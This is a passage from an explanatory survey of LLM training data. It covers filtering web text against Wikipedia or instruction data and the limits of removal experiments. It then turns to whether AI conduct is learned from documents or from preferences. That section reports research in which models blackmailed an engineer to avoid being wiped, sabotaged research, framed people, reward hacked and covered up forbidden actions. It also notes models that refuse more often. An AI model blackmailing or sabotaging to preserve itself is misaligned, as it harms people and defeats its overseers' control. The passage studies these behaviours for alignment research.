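The bundle's value depends on the text it replaces. It was better than the average page in the three weaker corpora and worse than the average page in the best one. This doesn't tell us whether Wikipedia itself helped or hurt. CORE mostly tests language and general knowledge, so the code and scientific papers may have lowered the bundle's average while Wikipedia raised it. For their largest model, Li's team added code and maths to the filtered pages, but no separate copy of Wikipedia.

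Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, removed sources one at a time from the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources. They pretrained a model with 1.5 billion weights on each reduced version, then tuned every model on the same question-answering data and tested it on 27 sets of questions.

| Source removed | Share of the text | Change in average score |
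|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb (selected web pages) | 7% | −1.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 |
| Social sources | 1% | +0.4 |

Wikipedia is also the second-smallest source here. For each 1% of the text removed, the score fell by about 0.14 for Wikipedia, 0.18 for Common Crawl and 0.39 for books. Per token, Wikipedia therefore helped about as much as ordinary web text and much less than books. But a change of 0.3 is probably too small to interpret, because removing the social sources raised the score by 0.4. Removing Wikipedia lowered scores on questions about Wikipedia text by 1.3, while removing Common Crawl lowered them by 3.2.

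Longpre's experiment probably understates how much Wikipedia contributes to a model's knowledge. Many of the tests supply a passage containing the answer, so the model doesn't have to recall it. The model trained without Wikipedia also saw some Wikipedia material during tuning, because the tuning data came from Natural Questions, a set of Google queries answered from Wikipedia. And other websites repeat much of what Wikipedia contains.

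A newer experiment, reported in *MixtureVitae* (2025), removed instruction data instead. The models were trained on 100 billion tokens from a mixture of web text, instruction data and other sources. Removing the instruction data lowered the score on GSM8K's maths problems from 47% to 3%, while removing the web text lowered it only to 41%. But the instruction data included the mixture's maths and reasoning material, so removing it also removed most of the model's maths training. The result shows a large effect of training on the test task, and is little evidence of whether instructions teach a model about other subjects.

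None of these experiments removed only Wikipedia from a large modern training mixture and then tested how well the model recalled facts without being given a passage, the task where an encyclopaedia should help most.

### Tests made of questions

One objection to the DataComp-LM result is that the tests favour instruction data. Most of the tests in CORE consist of questions, so a filter that selects for pages written as answers gives the model practice at the format. A minority of the tests measure recall, for example with *Jeopardy!* clues and about 20,000 factual statements to complete.

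Nait Saada and colleagues provide good evidence for this objection. They tried six sets of good examples for the filter and tested the resulting models on ARC-Easy's school science questions. The set that led to the highest score was ARC-Easy itself, though it had only about 2,250 documents. A filter can therefore raise a test score by selecting pages that resemble the test, even if those pages are no better in general.

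Nait Saada's team also found that the selected pages resemble the good examples less closely than people assume. When they used OpenOrca, a large set of instruction data, as the good examples and kept only the top-scoring pages, the models did better on ARC-Easy but got worse at predicting OpenOrca's own text. Some predicted it less well than a model trained on unfiltered pages. The formula for $s(x)$ explains this result, because strict filtering favours pages that are unlike the rest of the web, while many good examples are fairly similar to it. The team concludes that filters work mainly by removing bad pages.

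The amount of data removed helps explain why filtering with Wikipedia gave poor results for Li's team but worked in an earlier study. In that study, Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 with a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% raised the average score on questions by 2.5, but removing more than half raised it by only 0.7. Li's team removed 90% of pages. Wikipedia seems to work well for recognising junk but badly for choosing a small share of the web to train on. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites a similar 2021 finding that aggressive filtering lowered performance on many tasks because resemblance to the chosen examples was a poor proxy for quality.

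Longpre's team also tuned all its models on the same data before testing them, so practice at answering questions can't explain much of the gain from gentle filtering. Li's comparison of standards would be more convincing if its models had also been tuned on the same data before testing. Li and colleagues did check whether filtering with instruction data removes the benefit of later instruction tuning, and found that their final model still improved.

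### Filters and style

Filters also respond to how a page is written. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this with 100,000 web pages and three filters that rate educational value from 0 to 5. They told a large language model to rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information.

The rewritten pages scored higher on average than the originals with every filter. The smallest increase was from 1.19 to 1.49, and the largest was from 1.17 to 1.60. Developers often keep pages that score at least 3. Between 5% and 7% of the rewritten pages reached that score even though their originals had scored 2 or lower. In a separate test of one filter on 26 subject areas, from science to books and literature, the rewritten pages scored higher on average in every area.

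Developers trained these filters to copy a language model's ratings of web pages, using a standard that didn't depend on Wikipedia. The filters can therefore pick up a preference for encyclopaedic style from the model. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 pages by the same criteria, and these ratings averaged 0.77 points below the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap on typical pages may be smaller.

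Some of the increase could also be deserved. A rewrite that removes menus and puts a confused explanation in order makes a page easier to learn from, even if it adds no information. The experiments on knowledge extraction showed that how a fact is presented strongly affects whether a model can use it later. But a spammer can rewrite worthless or malicious pages in the same way to get them into a training corpus, and a filter that responds mainly to style is unlikely to stop them.

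The study didn't test Li's instruction-based classifier, which probably gives higher scores to pages that sound like a helpful forum answer, just as a Wikipedia-based classifier gives higher scores to pages that sound like an encyclopaedia. Li's team also found that people's judgements of page quality were of limited use for choosing training data.

### What developers use as the standard now

Google's PaLM used a standard much like GPT-3's, and for LLaMA, Meta looked for pages like those that Wikipedia cites as references.

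Newer filters usually combine several standards. For *GneissWeb*, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) used Li's instruction-based classifier together with one of their own. Their own classifier's examples of good text were 190,000 synthetic textbooks, stories and how-to articles, plus 10,000 web pages that a language model had rated highly for educational value. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a similar blend of highly rated pages, instruction data, real educational material and synthetic textbooks.

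Emami Gohari and colleagues at IBM also set different thresholds for different subjects. Medical and scientific pages tend to be hard to read, so a single readability limit would remove many good ones. Their method kept about 10 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens, and models trained on the filtered text scored 2.73 points higher on 11 tests than models trained on the full corpus. They argue that filters that discard 90% of pages leave too little text for the first stage of pretraining.

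Ratings of educational value are closer to preference data than to either of the older standards, because the filter is trained to predict a judge's decisions, much as a reward model is. The judge is usually another language model that was itself trained on preference data.

These standards work best for standard English. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that classifiers can remove good text written in dialect or colloquial language. For Arabic, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that large studies of such filters are still limited.

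### What encyclopaedias leave out

Wikipedia's rules exclude how-to guides and advice. The *Oppenheimer* article, for example, names the film's editor but doesn't explain how to edit a film or advise parents on whether a ten-year-old should see it. Wikipedia articles also contain almost no conversation and very little code.

These gaps probably explain some of the results in Ma's experiment. When the team trained the model on the half of the web pages that best matched Wikipedia and books, it scored 53.5% on ARC-Easy's science questions, five points higher than with randomly chosen pages. But its score fell from 69.4% to 65.2% on PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of the physical world, and from 46.5% to 42.0% on HellaSwag, which asks how everyday situations continue.

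A standard based on instruction data has gaps too. Ma and colleagues found that models trained on pages from Li's filter predicted code less well than models trained on a deliberately varied selection. They call this a collapse in the coverage of code, which seems too strong, since models trained on the filtered pages still did better on code than models trained on random pages.

Their own method chooses pages that differ from those already chosen. It represents each page as a vector $z$ and gives it the score

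$$\ell(z)=\sum_i \frac{\tilde z_i^{\,2}}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}$$

Here $\tilde z_i$ measures how strongly the page expresses theme $i$, $\sigma_i^2$ is that theme's share of the pages chosen so far, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A theme that makes up 10% of the chosen pages has a weight of about 10, and one that makes up 0.1% has a weight of about 1,000. The score does not measure page quality. On the seven language tests, the method averaged 48.9%, better than random selection but below the 50.2% from Li's filter. The best overall results came from using Li's filter on the web pages and this method on a separate collection of code.

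### What instruction sets leave out

Instruction sets cover many kinds of request but far fewer subjects than Wikipedia. Olmo 3 Instruct's tuning set has less than a third as many prompts as English Wikipedia has articles, so even if every prompt were about a different article, most articles would have no prompt about them.

The gap is larger in languages with few speakers. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) describes adapting an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two steps. Further pretraining on Macedonian text brought large gains, many of them on tests of factual recall, and instruction tuning then added about two points on average. The comparison favours pretraining, because the team started from a version of Llama that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. Still, pretraining on general text gave the model knowledge and fluency in Macedonian,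 which it had lacked more than practice at answering.

The period a dataset covers also matters. Longpre's team pretrained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, then tuned and tested them on tasks such as classifying news articles from different years. Each year between the pretraining text and the test lowered the score by about 0.4 on average, even when the tuning data came from the same year as the test. Each year between the tuning data and the test lowered it by about 2.8. Recent tuning data therefore mattered more for these tasks, but it couldn't fully make up for old pretraining text.

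### Breadth at a fixed budget

Developers with a limited number of examples have to choose between more kinds of task and more examples of each. The FLAN experiments showed that adding kinds of task helps, but they did not hold the size of the training data constant. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2025) kept the total number of examples fixed in *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models' Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics*.

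The researchers began with an artificial task in which each instruction is a rule for replacing letters. The rule "aa becomes bac", for example, turns *caaba* into *cbacba*. They trained small models from scratch on a million examples and tested them on rules they had never seen. Models trained on fewer than 300 different rules failed, despite having thousands of examples of each, while models trained on more than 1,000 rules succeeded with at most 1,000 examples of each. With 10,000 or more rules, it hardly mattered if some were much more common than others.

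The pattern held for real instruction data, though less sharply. A coding model tuned on 18,000 programming examples and 2,000 general instructions averaged 67.1% on programming tests, compared with 66.4% for the same model tuned on 75,000 programming examples. Replacing more of the programming examples eventually lowered the score, so a specialist model still needs many examples from its own field.

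To train a general model, the team added 10,000 examples to 10,000 maths, coding and logic problems. The average score was 39.1 when the added examples were more problems of the same kind and 44.9 when they were varied instructions from OpenOrca. Training on 80,000 problems of the original kind raised the average only to 41.7. Much of the gain from OpenOrca came from IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, where the score rose from 25.3 to 43.9. Excluding IFEval, the average rose by less than two points.

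Preference data seems to follow a similar pattern. *COIG-P* (2025), which describes a large set of Chinese preference data, found that training on a mixture of areas such as chat, logic, maths and code generally worked better than training on one. Some areas made the model worse when used alone, but continuing novels alone improved it considerably.

A fairly small set of varied instructions can prepare a model for a wide range of requests, but a model answering from memory needs training text that covers each fact it is asked for. In Zhang's experiment, the prompt contains the new rule, so a model that has practised on 1,000 rules can apply one it has never seen.

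## Whether conduct is learned from preferences or from documents

When a model admits that it doesn't know who edited *Oppenheimer*, refuses a dangerous request, or accepts being switched off, developers usually credit preference training, because a judge can mark down an invented name or a reckless answer. But pretraining text also contains many descriptions of how AI systems behave, from science fiction about murderous computers to research papers on models that deceive their testers. When a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the most likely continuation may depend on how that text portrays AI assistants.

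Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals its developers and users don't want. The worry that writing about misaligned AI helps produce it is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

### Pretraining on documents about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of this worry. The team compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and mid-trained on another 50 billion. The first model was trained on ordinary text. For the second, the team used a blocklist to remove material about AI and about hostile non-human minds, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

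The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote them from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The bad option always offers something useful for many different goals, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown.

For each of the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and podcasts, language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind, in forms such as news reports, lectures and film plots. Each document described an AI in a similar situation, the option it chose, and why it rejected the other. The models wrote none for the 1,503 textbook scenarios, so the results on those show whether the effect carried over.

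| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The last row matters most. The documents about good behaviour had almost as large an effect on scenarios they didn't cover as on those they did, and adding them worked much better than removing the bad examples. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Picking at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% could mean it had hardly any preference between the options. Documents about misbehaviour raised the figure to 51% on the matching scenarios and had no effect on the others.

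Tice's team then gave all four models the same post-training, based on Olmo 3's instruction data and preference pairs, with roughly two million conversations and 270,000 pairs. This didn't erase the difference between the ordinary model and the one trained on the good documents. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, while the other chose it 9% of the time.

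After post-training, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, which simple imitation doesn't explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many descriptions of a bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. If that's right, part of the benefit comes from the subject of the documents rather than the example they set. However, some versions given the bad documents only late in training stayed worse after post-training, so the order of the data also matters.

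The good documents also worked when they were added late. A model that trained on 500 million tokens of them at the very end of base training made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model that trained on more than ten times as many tokens of them throughout. Developers can therefore train an existing model on such documents instead of starting over. Training on the documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests by two to four points. On PIQA, which tests practical physical knowledge, the score fell from 66% to 55% for the model that trained on them throughout.

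These results have serious limits. The documents were written around the test scenarios, and the textbook scenarios came from the same question-writer in the same two-choice form. A model could therefore do well by recognising which option sounds like the virtuous AI in the documents. Choosing an option is also much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools, and models of this size can't do such tasks. Each run took about 20,000 processor-hours, so the team couldn't repeat runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

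The comparison is also somewhat unfair to post-training. Its safety examples, including 26,000 of the preference pairs, mostly concerned users asking for toxic or dangerous material, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. The comparison shows that preference training on one set of risks had little effect on another. Training on preferences about deception might well have closed the gap.

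### Preferences used during pretraining

The idea of shaping conduct before post-training predates these experiments. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used preference scores during pretraining. They trained models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to reduce offensive language, leaks of personal information, and Python code that breaks the standard style guide.

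Their best method gave each sentence or line of code $x^i$ a label $c^i$, "good" if its score reached a threshold and "bad" otherwise. The model then learned to predict the labels and the text together, by maximising

$$\log \pi(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

In use, the prompt starts with the "good" label, so the model continues with the kind of text that followed that label in training. The model has still learned from the bad text, but as an example of what follows the other label. The average offensiveness score of its output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Discarding the bad documents also worked fairly well, but on two of the three tasks it damaged the model's general ability more than any other method tested. Three years later, Tice's team similarly found that adding good examples worked better than filtering out bad ones.

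Korbak's team also compared labels throughout pretraining with labels added only later. The score for leaks of personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 when they covered the second half of training, and 0.0023 when they covered roughly the last tenth. The models that started late also saw fewer labelled tokens, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of starting early from that of more feedback. The scores came from an automatic classifier for offensive comments, a detector of personal information and a program that checks code style, not from people comparing texts, as the paper's title might suggest. The experiment shows that a quality signal can be useful in pretraining, for models about a fiftieth the size of Tice's.

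### Anthropic's experiments with blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took extreme actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out.

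Kutasov's team first looked for the cause of the misbehaviour. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, most of its data for harmless behaviour came from ordinary chat RLHF, which included no examples of a model using tools such as email. The team think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining and continues the prompt as if it were the opening of a thriller. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. One would expect this if safety training had tied good conduct to a character called Claude without changing how the model represents other AIs.

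The experiments mainly used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the base models behind them. All of these had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so none could have learned about the test from the web. The team tried four main kinds of training data:

- Cases like the test put an AI with a strong goal in a position to reach it unethically, for instance by sabotaging a rival system. The training responses show it declining to.
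- In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and asks what to do, and the assistant gives a careful answer. The assistant never has to act.
- The constitution documents are model-written texts in many styles about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the values the company wants the model to have and its reasons for them.
- The stories are fiction about AI characters who behave well, often in ordinary difficult conversations, with narration of how the character reaches a decision.

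The first two kinds are chat transcripts, so they are instruction data. The figures below are averages over three dilemmas, about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
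| The same, with more cases | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The team was surprised that training on ten thousand transcripts of an AI resisting almost exactly the temptations in the test removed only a third of the bad behaviour. The advice data had about a twenty-eighth as many tokens as the largest set of cases and worked as well, even though it included no tools and no threat to the AI.

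The model trained on advice also did best of those compared in separate automated audits, which put models in a wide range of other situations. Training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in these audits. Anthropic had seen the same limited effect in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training on cases like the test cut its blackmail rate nearly to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues call training on such cases risky because it makes a model look better on the test without making it much better elsewhere.

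The results for documents and stories are not directly comparable with the others, because the team trained a base model on them and then on a small set of general chats. Training on a large set of constitution documents, including many stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Neither the constitution nor the stories discuss blackmail in such a setting, so the training generalised to a new situation.

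Anthropic did this work on its own models with its own tests, and outsiders would have trouble repeating it. But the main comparisons are between versions of one model, so they are more informative than a comparison between different companies' models would be.

### Whether the effect of documents lasts

Kutasov's team applied reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour to four versions of a Haiku-sized model. The versions that had already been trained on constitution documents were ahead of the others at the start and remained so.

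Other groups have had less success. OpenAI followed up Tice's work in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). According to a summary of the results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), the effects of the documents tended to disappear during training for reasoning, and there was no clear improvement on realistic chats or tasks with tools.

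Baines's own experiments help explain why the results differ. The team invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to trading runs. The clerk can follow a charter, which ranks crews by things like skill and how little work they have had lately, or it can pick the cheapest crew. The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model in the study, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, then tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the charter and the lowest price later favored different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A version trained on documents about clerks who save money, then tuned on the same examples, chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents had therefore determined which rule each model learned from the examples.

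The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk chose a cheaper crew over the charter's choice. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. Conversely, 164 examples of following the charter cut the second model's preference for cheap crews from 92% to 46%.

In ordinary conversation, however, the model that had stopped following the charter could still recall its rules, and its answers put them ahead of profit about as often as before. Testers who only asked about its values would not have detected the change.

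Changing the training method had a similar effect. In a smaller Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the team tuned the model on examples, but by only 8 points when they used reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task. Some models that wrote out their reasoning quoted phrases from the charter but still picked the cheapest crew.

These findings are compatible with Anthropic's, because its reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the constitution documents also encouraged. Baines and colleagues likewise found that documents help when later training agrees with them or leaves the matter open. Problems arise when even a few later examples disagree, which is likely in a real company, where training data come from many teams and reward many things. The experiment used an invented world, and most results come from a single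 run. A model's training data also contain far more text supporting a value like honesty than supporting an imaginary shipping charter, so honesty may be harder to dislodge.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports another negative result, this time on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the checker. Models that learn to do this can start misbehaving in unrelated ways, perhaps because cheating fits the character of a bad AI. The researchers trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find loopholes. They hoped a model that believed this could learn to reward hack without misbehaving in other ways, but the documents didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour. Tice's team also looked for protection against this kind of spreading misbehaviour and found none.

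### How far preference training carries over

The blackmail results are among the better evidence that preference training generalises narrowly. RLHF on chats made Claude 4 behave acceptably in chats but left gaps once the model could send emails. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which looks at teaching models concern for animals, likewise reports that fine-tuning works well in chatbots but tends to fail in agents. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads this work at Anthropic and was writing seven months after the company described its improved methods, so those methods evidently hadn't solved the problem. The post also mentions cyber attacks by AI systems, including Claude, on real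 people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

When trained conduct fails to carry over to new situations, narrow training data may be more responsible than the use of preferences or rewards. Kutasov's team kept the user requests in their harmlessness training unchanged but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools, which the model never needed. Scores on the blackmail-style tests then improved noticeably faster during reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including ones outside the subjects used in training, and the gains persisted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour. Rewards can evidently teach conduct that carries over if the scenarios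 are broad enough, much as varied instructions did in the FLAN experiments.

Preference data also depends on the judge. Kutasov's team once used the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF to select the best transcripts of an AI resisting temptation. This worked worse than keeping every transcript in which the AI resisted. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations. A preference model trained on chats can't be expected to rank responses to a blackmail opportunity well.

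*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had only been instruction-tuned and sometimes chose blackmail in Anthropic's scenario. Filtering out the tuning examples that showed an unwanted trait often failed to remove the trait. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers got rid of the blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not. The answers therefore carried something from the model that wrote them, which a filter couldn't find by reading them one at a time.

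It's hard to name any aspect of conduct that only preference data has been shown to teach. A direct test would train two models on the same documents and example answers, add preference pairs for one, and compare how they behave in unfamiliar situations, but none of these studies did this. Tice's team applied instruction tuning and preference training together, and Kutasov's team mostly used example answers because they are quicker to work with. The nearest evidence is that preference pairs improved Olmo 3 Think where further imitation training had failed, but that result concerns benchmark performance, and the pairs were made without a judge.

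There is a good argument that preferences should teach something documents can leave out. A judge who picks one of two replies has to decide what to do when an honest answer is unkind, while a document can praise honesty and kindness without addressing that conflict. Each of the 164 shipping examples also showed which of two conflicting considerations took priority, and together they outweighed 190 million tokens of description. Because they were example answers, the experiment shows that covering conflicts is valuable, but it doesn't show that the data must be preferences.

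### Format, examples and reasons

These experiments do not cleanly separate documents from demonstrations. Tice's documents describe AI systems making choices, so they are demonstrations told in the third person. Baines's charter documents also contained many worked examples. After tuning on only five of the charter's seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 19% of the time without the charter documents and 53% with them. When the team replaced the worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions of the same length, the gain shrank. In a second setting, with a made-up programming language, tuning on some of the rules made models less likely to follow the rest, even though they had trained on documents describing all of them.

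Description alone can have some effect on conduct. *Social Priors* (2026) found that training models on documents that describe the people who use AI, without demonstrating any response to them, changed how far the models trusted and cooperated with others. But for teaching a specific rule, examples seem to matter a lot, wherever they appear in the training data.

Format does affect factual recall. Kutasov's team turned each set of constitution documents into chats in which a user asked about Claude's values and the assistant answered with the document's content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. The team suggests that chat training on unfamiliar facts may teach a model that the assistant makes things up when asked about the subject, which is close to what Gekhman and colleagues found for unknown facts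 in general. The difference was much smaller on open-ended questions about values, which depend more on behaviour.

Reasons made a bigger difference to conduct than format did. When the training cases resembled the test, both sets of responses showed the AI resisting temptation, but only one set worked through why it should. Training on that set reduced misbehaviour to 3%, compared with 15% for the other. With the advice data, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, only slightly less often than with no extra training.

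This evidence may not isolate the effect of the reasoning. To get the better responses, the team had instructed the model to be transparent, to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to people. Those responses may therefore have shown better values and recommended better decisions, as well as giving more reasoning. Testing the effect of the reasoning alone would require deleting it from the good responses, leaving the decisions unchanged and training again.

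Even so, it is more useful to distinguish data that explain a choice from data that show only the wanted output. This distinction accounts for the strangest result here, that a small set of chats about other people's problems improved an AI's own conduct more broadly than thousands of examples of the right conduct. An example of an AI declining to blackmail Kyle doesn't show whether it is protecting his privacy, accepting a legitimate decision, or just avoiding risk. An explanation rules out some of these reasons. Preference pairs have the same weakness as bare examples, because they train the reward model on which response was preferred, without the reason.

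Models need examples as well as reasons. Some recited the charter but still hired the cheapest crew, and Kutasov and colleagues got their best results by combining reasons with examples.

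## Whether a model needs to hold facts in its weights

A model with a search tool can look up who edited *Oppenheimer* without having learned the name. If it can do the same for most facts, teaching them in training looks wasteful, and developers could use the weights for skills such as reasoning and searching.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, has made the best-known argument that a model can do without most facts in its weights. In a 2025 post quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he described a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion weights that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that pretraining does two unrelated things, giving the model knowledge and making it intelligent. He thinks the knowledge may even do harm, because models rely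 on it too much and do badly on anything unlike the internet. He guesses that a billion weights could be enough for a model that reasons well, recognizes when it lacks a fact, and looks it up.

The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, gives a practical reason to keep facts out of a model's weights. When a large model picks out the most important email in someone's inbox, it also has to run its calculations through the weights that store the order of the kings of England. A small model without such facts could run on a phone all day at almost no cost.

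Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on textbook-like text, much of it synthetic, and aimed for reasoning more than a broad store of facts.

### How many facts fit in a model

In a 2024 follow-up to their biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li measured, in bits, how much factual knowledge a model can store. Identifying one of $n$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so an invented person's employer, drawn from a list of 263, takes about 8 bits. All of one person's details together take 47.6 bits.

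They trained models with up to half a billion weights on as many as 20 million people and calculated the bits stored per weight:

$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2\frac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + \log_2\frac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $P$ is the number of weights, $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million) and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of details. The model's losses on the names and the details are $p_1$ and $p_2$. The formula credits a model with all 47.6 bits per person if it assigns every correct detail a probability of 1 ($p_2 = 0$), and with none of them if it only guesses.

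When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits of factual information per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, the figure was about 1 bit. Compressing the finished model to 8 bits per weight made no real difference, but compressing it to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits of information per weight.

For a model with 8 billion weights, 2 bits per weight comes to 16 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li put English Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and all English textbooks at no more than 16 billion, and believe that the two together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. That is at most 0.68 bits per word, so Wikipedia's share would be

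$$4.5\times10^9 \times 0.68 \approx 3.1\times10^9 \text{ bits}$$

| 8-billion-weight model | Capacity | Share taken up by Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 16 billion bits | 19% |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 8 billion bits | 38% |
| Seen 1,000 times, then compressed to 4 bits per weight | 5.6 billion bits | 55% |

On these figures, a fairly small model has room for every fact in Wikipedia.

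The least certain number is the 0.68 bits per word, which is a belief rather than a measurement. At 2 bits per word, Wikipedia would take up more than half of the 16 billion bits. The calculation also applies a result from models with half a billion weights to one 16 times larger, and it sets aside no capacity for grammar or reasoning, which the biography models hardly needed.

The assumption about repetition matters most. When seven-eighths of the training text was unrelated to the facts being tested and each fact appeared 100 times, the model's capacity to store those facts fell 20-fold. With 1,000 appearances, it fell only 1.3-fold. Marking the useful passages with a special token, similar to labelling them with a web address, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture was far below one-eighth, and a fact that other websites don't repeat would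 appear a few times at most.

*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) gives a far more pessimistic estimate, that memorising all of Wikidata would take a trillion weights and 100 passes over the data. Some of the difference arises because Wikidata has entries for many things that have no Wikipedia article. The paper also reports that models store redundant facts separately and that facts learned later can overwrite earlier ones, so a model trained on real facts may use its weights less efficiently than one trained on invented biographies.

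### What models recall without searching

Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 201 models questions that ranged from famous facts to the founding years of obscure museums and the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. The models had no search tool. Across 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, the share of correct answers closely followed the number of weights $P$, counted in billions:

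$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.24 + 0.159\,\log_{10} P$$

Multiplying the number of weights by ten therefore adds about 16 percentage points to the score. The first three rows below are estimates from this line, and the rest are measured scores.

| Model | Correct without search |
|---|---|
| Typical open model, 1 billion weights | 24% |
| Typical open model, 8 billion weights | 39% |
| Typical open model, 1 trillion weights | 72% |
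| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% |

GPT-5.1 scored lower than the older GPT-4.1, although models became much better at reasoning between the two releases. Letting models reason before answering raised scores by only 2.3 points on average. Caution explains some cases where newer models scored lower. Recent Claude Opus models decline to answer more often, and a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer.

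The close fit with size partly results from how Li built the test. Li sorted the questions by which of six increasingly large models could answer them, and dropped any that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. Scores on the remaining questions were bound to rise with size to some extent.

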